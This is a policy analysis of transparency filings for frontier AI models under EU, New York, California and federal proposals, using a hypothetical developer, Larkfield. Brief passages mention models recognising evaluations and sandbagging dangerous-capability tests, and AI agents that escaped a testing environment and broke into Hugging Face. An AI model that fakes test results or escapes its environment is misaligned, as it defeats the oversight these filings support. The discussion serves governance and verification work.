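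Filling in a form like this shouldn't take long if the developer has run its tests carefully. Many of the criteria need only a few sentences, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. They also warn that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test or the model. A company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test, though an official could at least tell from the description that the test was useless.

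### How developers' reports compare with the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers applied the criteria independently, and then all three resolved the differences. They sent draft scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

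At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria for some test, and eight of these were fully met somewhere. No report met the other seven. But a single test usually did much worse than this combined total:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, laboratory protocols test | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best result for any test | 11 of 23 |
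| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result for any test | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusions. The companies could fix some other omissions by copying each other. For the virology test, Gemini's report included margins of error but no human scores, while the other two included human scores but no margins of error.

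The companies hadn't seen STREAM when they wrote these reports, so the scores don't show that they ignored it. Reed and colleagues had also helped write the standard and had to use some judgement to apply it. But they chose three of the most detailed reports available at the time. Other companies had published much less, and some had published no report on their flagship model.

A far larger audit supports this finding. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and checked whether each included a few basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of the combinations.

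For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported on, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Part of this gap may come from how results were added to the database, since much of the data came from automatic conversion and leaderboards. A developer might have stated a setting in a long report that the conversion software did not process.

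The audit also found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so there is rarely another source to check a developer's figure against. Of the 181 groups of results from several organisations on the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for every test and didn't allow for chance, so chance variation on short tests probably explains some of the disagreement. Even so, an official who receives one unexplained score has little reason to assume that another tester would get the same one.

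### Objections to relying on test results

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use. If one of each were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately fail a test of a dangerous capability (sandbagging).

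A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. Signatories of the EU code must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of deception, such as training the model further on the kind of task in the test. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning may notice when it mentions being tested. Authorities could ask developers to state in their filings whether the testers looked for such signs and what they found.

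These methods don't remove the problem. A model can still pretend to be unable to break into a network, but it can't fake success if the tester checks that it got in. High scores on well-checked tests of dangerous capabilities therefore deserve more trust than low ones, and an official should ask for more evidence when a developer relies on a low score.

Developers also have reasons to choose tests that flatter their models, which for mathematics or coding means tests that produce high scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. If Larkfield tests ten equally good variants on a 1,000-question benchmark and reports only the best score, it can expect to gain about 2.3 percentage points through luck alone.

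In tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, a low score makes the model look safer, and a company can get one by using a weak prompt, allowing only one attempt and leaving the safeguards on. STREAM helps by including all these details, and results under other conditions, in its reporting criteria. The EU code goes further by requiring all the relevant results, but the company still decides which tests to run. Having an external tester choose the tests is a stronger remedy than any reporting requirement.

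Detailed results could also help people who want to misuse a model. An account of exactly how testers got a model to explain a dangerous procedure might serve as instructions. This is a good reason to leave some details out of a public report, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an authority that can store them securely. McCaslin and colleagues let developers remove sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen. A company can show other details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report.

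Finally, tests go out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to at least 74.2% in less than two years, partly because the later model had tools. Once most leading models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer shows which model is the most capable. A law that named a benchmark and a pass mark could be obsolete before it took effect.

A rule that developers report details such as the number of attempts and the margin of error lasts longer than a rule naming particular tests, because those details matter for any test. The results still need updating. Signatories of the EU code must send a new Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as at least as safe as an earlier one. They must also revise a report if better test methods, or changes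 such as new tools, seriously undermine their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Suppose Larkfield reported in March that Larkfield 4 couldn't attack a well-defended network. If testers found a better method in May that seriously undermined Larkfield's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, Larkfield would have to revise its report.

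## Stating where the model is supplied or used

The European Parliament's 2023 form had a field for the provider to list the Member States where it had supplied the model. The list would have shown officials which national authorities were concerned and given them a rough idea of whom a flaw could affect. If Larkfield 3 gave dangerous advice about medicines and Larkfield supplied it only in Poland and Germany, officials would know to call the health ministries of those two countries.

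Neither reason is strong under the final AI Act. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a provider has the same supervisor wherever in the Union it sells. National authorities still supervise the high-risk products built on these models, but each product has its own database entry, which lists its Member States. Most providers of online models would list all twenty-seven countries, so an official would learn nothing about the people affected from their entries. A count of users in each country would be more informative, and a company that bills its customers could easily produce one.

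The Union's outer border matters much more, because a company takes on a provider's duties by placing its model on the Union market.

### Placing a model on the EU market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially in the Union, even free of charge. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this applies wherever the company is based, though a provider based outside the Union must normally appoint an authorised representative before supplying the model there.

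Under this definition, a model is placed on the market only once. If Larkfield opened its API to Europeans in March and published the weights in September, the legal date would be in March, even though the September release might change the risk far more. A form should therefore record a date for each method of supply.

The Commission's guidelines give examples of placing on the market, which it applies case by case. For Larkfield they would work out like this:

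| What Larkfield does | On the EU market? | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens its API to European programmers | Yes | Larkfield |
| Builds the model into its own chatbot, on a website or in an app store | Yes | Larkfield |
| Uploads the weights to a public site for download | Yes | Larkfield |
| Copies the model onto a Munich bank's own servers | Yes | Larkfield |
| Sells it to a Boston firm, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Europe | Yes, once the app is on sale there | Larkfield |
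| Makes the same sale, but clearly forbids any use in the EU | Yes, once the app is on sale there | The Boston firm |

The last two cases are the difficult ones. Larkfield could become an EU provider through the app made by Harwick, the Boston firm, without ever dealing with a European customer. To avoid this, Larkfield must have excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products that other companies intend to sell there. Blocking European visitors from its own website probably wouldn't be enough, because the block doesn't restrict Harwick. A term in Harwick's contract excluding the EU would be much better evidence.

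If Larkfield excludes the Union and Harwick sells there anyway, Harwick takes on the duties for a model it didn't train. It would have to document the training data and compute, which only Larkfield knows, and Larkfield would probably have no duty under the Act to help. If the model were Larkfield 3, Harwick would also be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to deal with the Commission. A field for excluded territories would be more useful than Parliament's list of countries because an official could use it to work out which company to contact.

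### New York and China

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers more kinds of activity. It applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, "in whole or in part". The act sets no minimum for the part, so a few engineers in Manhattan who worked on Larkfield 4's training could be enough. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for testing doesn't count as deploying it.

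The act doesn't define "operating". The natural reading is that the model runs on computers in the state, which would cover a data centre in Buffalo that served only customers in Japan. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that some research is exempt, including academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

China's rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in China, wherever the engineers and the computers are. Suppose Larkfield opens a Manhattan office. The three tests then give quite different answers for Larkfield 4:

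| Use of Larkfield 4 | EU | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot open to the public everywhere | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trained partly in Manhattan, sold only in Japan | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Run in Toronto to screen job applicants in Berlin | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Used only by researchers in Manhattan | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
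| Used only by researchers in Toronto | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

New York's disclosure statement must give the address of each office in the state, which at least shows where development might be happening. It need not list the places where the model is supplied, which would add little for a state official because any single connection with New York brings the model within scope.

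### Open weights

Once Larkfield publishes the weights of Larkfield 3, it can no longer tell where people use the model, because anyone can copy the files and run them without connecting to Larkfield's servers. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. A count of 50,000 could mean 50,000 people, or a few companies whose servers download the files again at every restart. A single download could serve a hospital group with 10,000 staff. If a form required a list of countries, Larkfield could only guess or write "worldwide".

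It could still record several facts that an official could use:

| Field | Example for Larkfield 3 | Use to an official |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Planned for 4 May | Test the model, or warn likely targets, before then |
| Licence | Anyone may use, change and pass on the model | Work out which legal duties apply |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face and Larkfield's own site | Ask the sites to post a warning or remove the files |
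| File fingerprints | One for each file | Check whether a file found elsewhere is an exact copy |
| Known copies | Two cloud services; one compressed version | Contact the companies that run them |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the weights changes the code, so fingerprints would identify exact copies but not fine-tuned or compressed ones. For those, officials would need a registration field where developers name the model they started from. The list of known copies will always be incomplete. Even so, if most people used Larkfield 3 through a handful of cloud services, officials could reach most of its users by calling those services.

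The licence matters because of the EU's exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Suppose Larkfield also publishes a smaller model, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, under a licence that requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users to pay. The Commission wouldn't treat that licence as free and open-source, nor one that allows only non-commercial use or forbids redistribution. A licence may include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate to the risk. A developer can also lose the exemption by making money indirectly, for example by offering the model only on its own website and showing visitors paid advertisements.

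If the small model meets these conditions, Larkfield needs neither technical documentation nor a representative in the European Union. An official could tell from one line about the licence whether there was documentation to request. There might also be nobody in the Union responsible for answering questions about the model, so an email address would be more useful to the official than a list of countries.

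A licence that excluded Europeans would probably fail the conditions too, because the Commission expects anyone interested to be able to obtain the model and use it freely. If Harwick built the model into an app for Europe and became the model's provider, it probably couldn't claim the exemption.

### Models that stay inside the company

A field about supply doesn't cover a model that only its developer uses, and such a model can still do damage. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal testing environment. At that moment, "not supplied anywhere" could have been an accurate answer to Parliament's question.

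The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union, so screening applicants in Berlin is covered. Use in research is much less clear. If Larkfield used an unreleased model to write most of its chatbot's code, the model was arguably essential to the product. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so this use would probably not count.

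Early notification raises a similar difficulty. It can be due before training starts, but only a provider has to notify, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. A company that trained a very large model purely for its own research would have a good argument that it never had to notify anyone.

In California and New York, large frontier developers must send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In New York, a developer can propose a different schedule, but DIGIT must agree to it. Developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they review the risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how they manage the risk that a model will get around human oversight. DIGIT's incident report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

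These summaries could be the most useful filings in either state, because officials may receive them months before the public hears of a model, but their usefulness depends on what the company chose to assess. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" and sets no minimum contents, so Larkfield wouldn't have to name the model, describe its abilities or say how many employees used it. A company that skipped an assessment would have nothing to summarise that quarter, though it might be breaking its own framework, which is a separate violation.

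The revenue test leaves another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product on sale may have almost no revenue. It would then send no summaries, even though all use of its models is internal.

### Reporting how far AI automates research

Two proposals from 2026 would have developers report when they use models internally to do AI research, such as writing code, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. The most extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, which *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines as an AI system proposing, making, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement.

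State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, Senate bill S10731, in New York at the end of October. According to Fox-Sowell, the bill would require developers to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated and whether they use models to speed up work on future ones. Developers would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.

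The bill would apply to companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. This would include the laboratory with investors and no revenue, as well as Larkfield, which has spent $1.2 billion but earns too little to register under the current act.

DIGIT would gain the power to act on the reports by limiting the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research, where this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments.

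The other proposal is federal. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers make confidential quarterly disclosures to the government. These would use "auditable metrics" and describe how people oversee the automated research. Developers would also report material changes within four business days. For a change at noon on a Friday, the federal report would be due on Thursday, while New York's would be due by noon on Monday.

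In ARI's plan, the disclosures support binding federal safety standards and independent checks that companies meet them. Officials would review the standards on a fixed cycle, and faster research could make them obsolete before the next review. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on ARI's framework in late October, as a task force under Jay Clayton worked on the federal government's relationship with developers. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the related recommendation that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research.

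Some evidence supports the worry about obsolete standards. Ginns and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. At that pace, officials who reviewed a standard once a year would have to account for what used to be two years of progress.

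Developers already collect some of the figures. Anthropic has disclosed that its models write more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single figures in early 2025, and that AI leads 26% of its research and development work. OpenAI has said that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, doubling about every six weeks. But both companies chose what to publish. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that much of what regulators know comes from such voluntary disclosures or from employees who raise concerns, sometimes sacrificing their careers. Perrigo (2026) also pointed to companies' secrecy in *TIME*'s *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, calling an October report on their efforts to build self-improving AI "a rare look".

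The published figures also show how hard it would be to choose a measure. An elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher could be from 0.1 to 1.1, or from 10 to 110. The share of code written by AI can mislead too. If writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project and AI does 80% of it almost instantly, the project still takes 68 days. That is about one and a half times as fast, not five times.

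Nobody has settled what counts as automation. Programmers have used software to complete their lines of code for years, and few people would call that self-improving AI. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. If automation were measured as a single percentage, a company could lower it by having an employee click "approve" on every experiment without reading the details.

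A company where AI writes 90% of the code and engineers review every change may well be safer than one where AI writes 30% and nobody reviews it, so ARI's inclusion of human oversight is an important part of its proposal. On a form, an authority could ask Larkfield what share of last quarter's experiments its models chose and ran without a person approving each one, how much compute those experiments used, and which changes to its next model still needed a person's approval. Larkfield could answer from its logs, and an examiner could check a sample.

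Companies will also object that the figures would help competitors and foreign governments. That is a reason for ARI's confidential filing, but it isn't a strong reason to withhold the figures from an authority. The powers in the RAISE Act 2.0 create a harder problem. If a high figure could lead DIGIT to cut Larkfield's computing budget, Larkfield would have a strong incentive to report a low one. The licensed examiners would help, but only if they had enough access and time. Snyder says that outside researchers got limited information and only a few days in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

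A state is also probably the wrong authority to limit research computing. Larkfield might have its chips in Texas, its researchers in Toronto and only its customers in New York, and it would probably challenge in court DIGIT's power to restrict work done elsewhere. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argues for federal rules like those for carmakers, banks and drug companies, which would avoid that dispute. The quarterly report is much easier to defend. Large developers will send New York summaries of internal-use risk once the current act takes effect, and a few figures on automation would help its officials judge whether three months is a sensible interval between summaries.

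## What is published, what stays confidential and how filings are checked

Larkfield might be willing to tell an official how many experiments its models ran without human approval last quarter, but it wouldn't want a competitor to see the figure. A law therefore has to specify both what goes in each field of a filing and who can see it. Confidential filings are harder to check because only officials can spot a false figure in them, whereas rivals and researchers may also notice one that is published.

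### Four levels of access

Developers publish some information, which anyone can read, including customers, journalists, competitors and criminals. They share other information only with companies that build products on the model. A hospital's software supplier, for example, needs to know which languages the model handles badly. Developers also give information to the authority, some of which they all send unprompted and some of which they provide only on request.

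An official who has to request a fact must first have a reason to pick Larkfield, and Larkfield learns from the request that someone is interested. However, keeping a figure in Toronto prevents it from leaking from Brussels.

The EU uses all four levels. For Larkfield 3, the summary of training content is public. The notification reaches the Commission by default, as does the safety report if Larkfield has signed the code of practice. Most of the rest is in the technical documentation. The Model Documentation Form, by Oliver and Bommasani, marks each field with the readers who may have it:

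| Fields on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Design choices in training, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
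| Training compute and time | Figures | Order of magnitude or a range | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Office and national authorities get their versions only on request. The form has no column for the public, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information.

National authorities may not always be ready to use their column. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 Member States had told the Commission who their single point of contact for AI supervision was, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

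### Who gains and who is harmed

Publication helps some people and harms others, and the balance differs a good deal between fields:

| Field | Who gains if it is public | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and general contact | Customers, victims of an accident | Almost nobody |
| Model versions and release dates | Customers, researchers | The developer, if the model is still secret |
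| Limitations | Customers, the public | The developer's sales |
| Training compute | Researchers, legislators setting thresholds | The developer, slightly |
| Chip-days, parameters and tokens together | Researchers | The developer, whose rivals could copy its methods |
| Sources of training data | Authors and publishers | The developer, which may face lawsuits |
| Scores on dangerous-capability tests | Researchers, likely targets of attack | The public, if the details work as instructions |
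| Security measures | Few people | The developer and the public, if thieves use them |

Some of these harms are reasons for secrecy, but others are an intended effect of publishing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public summary exists partly so that copyright owners can judge whether a developer met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. Publishing the summary would harm a developer that ignored those conditions, but the law has little reason to prevent that harm.

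Fields also need to be judged together, because readers can sometimes calculate a confidential figure from two published ones. Suppose Larkfield published the training compute of Larkfield Lite (6.2 × 10^25 operations) and its size (500 billion parameters) but kept the number of training tokens confidential. Training compute is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens, so a competitor could divide the compute by six times the parameter count (3 × 10^12) and get about 21 trillion tokens, close to the true figure of 20 trillion. Larkfield would have had to withhold the compute or the size as well to protect the token count.

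Whether an entry about a known flaw should be public depends largely on how detailed it is. If Larkfield knows that a certain phrase switches off one of its filters, customers should be told that the filter is unreliable so they can add their own. They don't need the phrase itself, but the AI Office's testers do, because they couldn't otherwise check whether Larkfield had fixed the problem.

### Redactions and closed records

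California lets a frontier developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York allows redactions on similar grounds.

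An official in Sacramento who opens Larkfield's transparency report therefore sees the same redactions as a journalist does. Larkfield holds the full text, and the official would need an investigation or the company's cooperation to read it. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill before the House, handles this better. A developer could still redact its published report to keep information from rivals, but it would have to send the government the complete version.

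New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Law, as Bot Mutiny reported. From 2028, DIGIT, the office that will run New York's register, must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymous, combined information. Few companies are large enough to register, so keeping them anonymous will be difficult. If the report listed one theft of model weights in a year when the press had covered one such theft, readers could work out which company was involved. To prevent this, DIGIT may make the report so general that legislators learn little from it.

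Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report early and in detail, because a frank account of what went wrong would otherwise be evidence for anyone who wanted to sue. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, but they may have claims under other laws. The public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, which gives officials one source that doesn't depend on the developer's candour.

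### Two public lists

New York must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed. The New York General Business Law requires DIGIT to leave out the names and details of contact people but doesn't restrict publication of the rest of the statement, so DIGIT could arguably publish the list of owners too. The public-records exemption for incident reports doesn't obviously cover disclosure statements, so a journalist might be able to obtain one through a records request, although the state could withhold parts of it under the general exemption for trade secrets. The requirement to publish the list doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and the portal where companies register requires a login.

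Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should be more informative because it names models. Providers have had to notify the Commission of such models since August 2025, and several companies have surely trained models with more than 10^25 operations, so there should be a list with at least a few names by now.

It is doubtful whether a list of designated models exists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Commission's new staff and reporting tools at some length but mentions neither a list nor any designated model. One legal practice note claims that the Commission designated three models in May 2026, but this remains unconfirmed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to comment when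 journalists asked in September which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

The Commission may have a legitimate reason for being slow to list models, since a developer can notify it months before a model has a public name. If the Commission listed "Larkfield 5" in January, Larkfield's competitors would learn that a large new model was coming, and roughly how large. The Commission could avoid this by listing each model on the day it went on the market. That would do the developer almost no harm, and a software company in Lyon could check whether the strictest rules applied to the model it was about to buy.

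### The register as a target for theft

A spy might find a register worth stealing even though it contains no model weights. The filings could describe how each laboratory protects its weights, which attacks on its safeguards have worked, and what it expects its next model to do and when. Without the register, a thief would normally have to break into every laboratory separately to collect this information.

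Suppose ten developers each keep a sensitive filing, and each has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen. If the authority also keeps copies of all ten and has the same 2% chance of a theft, the risk to each filing roughly doubles, to about 4% (1 − 0.98²). More seriously, a single theft could now expose all ten. The 2% is invented, but the authority would need much better security than the average developer for the added risk to be small.

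In its first questions to developers, sent in August, the AI Office asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. A complete answer describes a developer's security measures, so the AI Office now holds that information as well as the developer.

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. New York's section on the disclosure statement has no comparable rule. This matters little while the statement contains only names, addresses and owners, but it would matter if DIGIT used its power to require developers to add compute or test results.

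Advocates of registration would also limit the sensitive information that could be stolen from a registry. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly would leave the models and data with the developers, and McKernon and colleagues would keep the locations of data centres out of the filings.

An authority could let developers keep the most dangerous material instead of filing it. Larkfield, for example, might file a short statement that testers had bypassed its biology filter by a known method, and let an official read the method at the office of its European representative. Officials could not search every company's methods together under this arrangement, so it suits only the few details whose theft could hurt people. Compute totals and release dates belong in the database, where officials can compare them.

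### Checking a filing from a desk

The simplest check is whether a filing's figures are consistent with each other. For training compute, the utilisation check tests whether the reported chip-days and operations imply a plausible efficiency. This catches careless mistakes and carelessly falsified figures, but it can miss figures that were falsified consistently. If Larkfield halved both figures for Larkfield Lite, reporting 3.1 × 10^25 operations and 0.9 million chip-days, the implied utilisation would still be 40% and the filing would pass the check.

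An official could then turn to outside estimates, but Anthropic's disclosure in December showed that a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so an official could use these estimates to catch only large lies. If Larkfield trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24 to stay below the EU threshold, the report would be too low by a factor of 2.2, which is within that error. If the real figure were 2 × 10^26, the report would be too low by a factor of 22, and an outsider might well notice. Invoices from a cloud provider would be much stronger evidence, because another company wrote them and has its own reasons to keep them accurate.

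Reviewers can't check some claims from documents alone, such as that a developer's tests were thorough or that a risk is acceptable, because these rest on judgements rather than measurements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Companies would remain free to choose, but they would have to disclose what they had chosen.

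The proposal would help officials compare developers' reasons for ending their tests. If Larkfield stopped testing after three days because its budget ran out, and a rival stopped after new attacks had failed for two weeks, an official could immediately see the difference. The proposal wouldn't show whether either company had described its reasons honestly.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has been able to demand information since 2 August 2026 and began doing so on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he has seen the process from their side. He found the Office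 very cooperative before August, and takes the letters to mean that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv, which published them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they protect their models, including the buildings and machines, against theft by people or by AI;
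- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies hadn't published the summary of their training content or hadn't answered earlier, informal questions.

The minimum contents of the technical documentation, listed in Annex XI, do not include protection against theft or monitoring after release, so the Office had to request this information from any company that hadn't signed the code. For the copyright letters, by contrast, the Office could identify which companies to write to without any confidential information, because it is easy to notice when a company has failed to publish a public document.

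Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she said the safety questions hadn't gone to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Informal contact saves work but leaves a weaker record than a formal answer. A company that ignores a request gets another and then risks a fine. Companies can also be fined for giving false information in reply to a formal request, while a vague assurance in a meeting may have no legal consequences.

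### Looking at the model itself

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also commission an independent evaluation of a model, with access that may include its source code. Such an evaluation is the best way to check a claim about capabilities. If Larkfield reported that Larkfield 4 solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the evaluators could run the tasks again. They would learn much less about compute or data, because a finished model contains no record of how many operations were used to train it.

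Checks are weaker when evaluators get access to a model late. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes such a delay. In three months a developer can release an improved version, as Moonshot did between July and October, and evaluators would then be testing a model that customers had begun to leave.

Governments are considering putting evaluators inside the companies to avoid such delays. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts' advice on what it calls embedded evaluations. An official who worked at Larkfield every week could learn things that a form leaves out, by seeing a model before release and hearing staff disagree about it. The official might also come to share Larkfield's assumptions or hope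 to work there, so an authority would want to rotate its officials.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no consistency check would catch, such as a second set of test results. People who work with providers can report violations securely through an AI Office tool, and companies that build products on a model have a separate channel. The European Commission promises to treat these reports confidentially. Customers may file more reports than employees, since they are often the first to find that a model can't do what its documentation claims.

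California's law includes special protection for whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who knows that Larkfield's compute figure is wrong is more likely to be an engineer who schedules the chips, or a contractor. California's general employment law may still protect an employee who reports a breach of the law to the government, but the engineer would first have to work out that the wrong figure is a breach. People who are unsure whether the law protects them will often say nothing.

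### Auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would report on the largest developers at least every six months.

An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is less suited to checking claims about particular models, because a company may release and replace several between audits. A six-month interval is better but still longer than the three months between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. An auditor could compensate by choosing a few of the year's filings at random and asking for the logs behind them. The developer wouldn't know in advance which filings would be chosen, so it would have a reason to keep them all accurate.

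Someone also has to decide who is qualified to do these checks. California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Illinois's audits begin a year earlier, so the first auditors will probably start work before any American state has certified any. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

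Independence may be the harder requirement, since an auditor that Larkfield picks and pays has a reason not to upset the company. An authority could instead choose the auditor and charge Larkfield for the work, as New York will charge developers for DIGIT's running costs. The FRONTIER Act's licences also help, because an auditor that approved false filings could lose its right to work for any developer.

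### Penalties for false statements

A penalty deters a developer from lying only if the developer thinks someone might discover the lie. For a company of Larkfield's size, the AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million. Suppose Larkfield could gain €5 million by hiding a bad test result and launching on schedule. Even if the Commission always imposed the full fine, Larkfield's chance of being caught would have to exceed one in three for the expected fine to outweigh the gain.

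In New York, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. A company that stood to gain $5 million from a false statement would profit even if it were certain to be caught, unless the statement counted as several violations. This calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and the managers' consciences, which probably deter most companies more than the fine does.

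The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in September that it could do so in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports. Losing the European market would cost a large developer far more than €15 million. But the Commission is unlikely to recall a popular model over one wrong figure, so the threat does little to keep routine filings accurate.

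California's rule against false statements about catastrophic risk also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair to honest companies, since test results are uncertain. It means the state would have to prove what Larkfield knew as well as what was true, which is another reason to preserve the logs.

### The Carnegie recommendations

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, first set out California's "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, considered how to put that approach into practice.

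Besides more capacity for evaluating models, they recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say the state has to decide early which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the published safety frameworks should be, and how officials should choose which incident reports to read first. The order of reading matters because an office with five analysts and 200 reports could easily take days to reach the important one.

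The argument for starting with a law that mainly produces information is that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may act too late. This is persuasive only if the information is accurate, and California has done less to verify disclosures than to require them.

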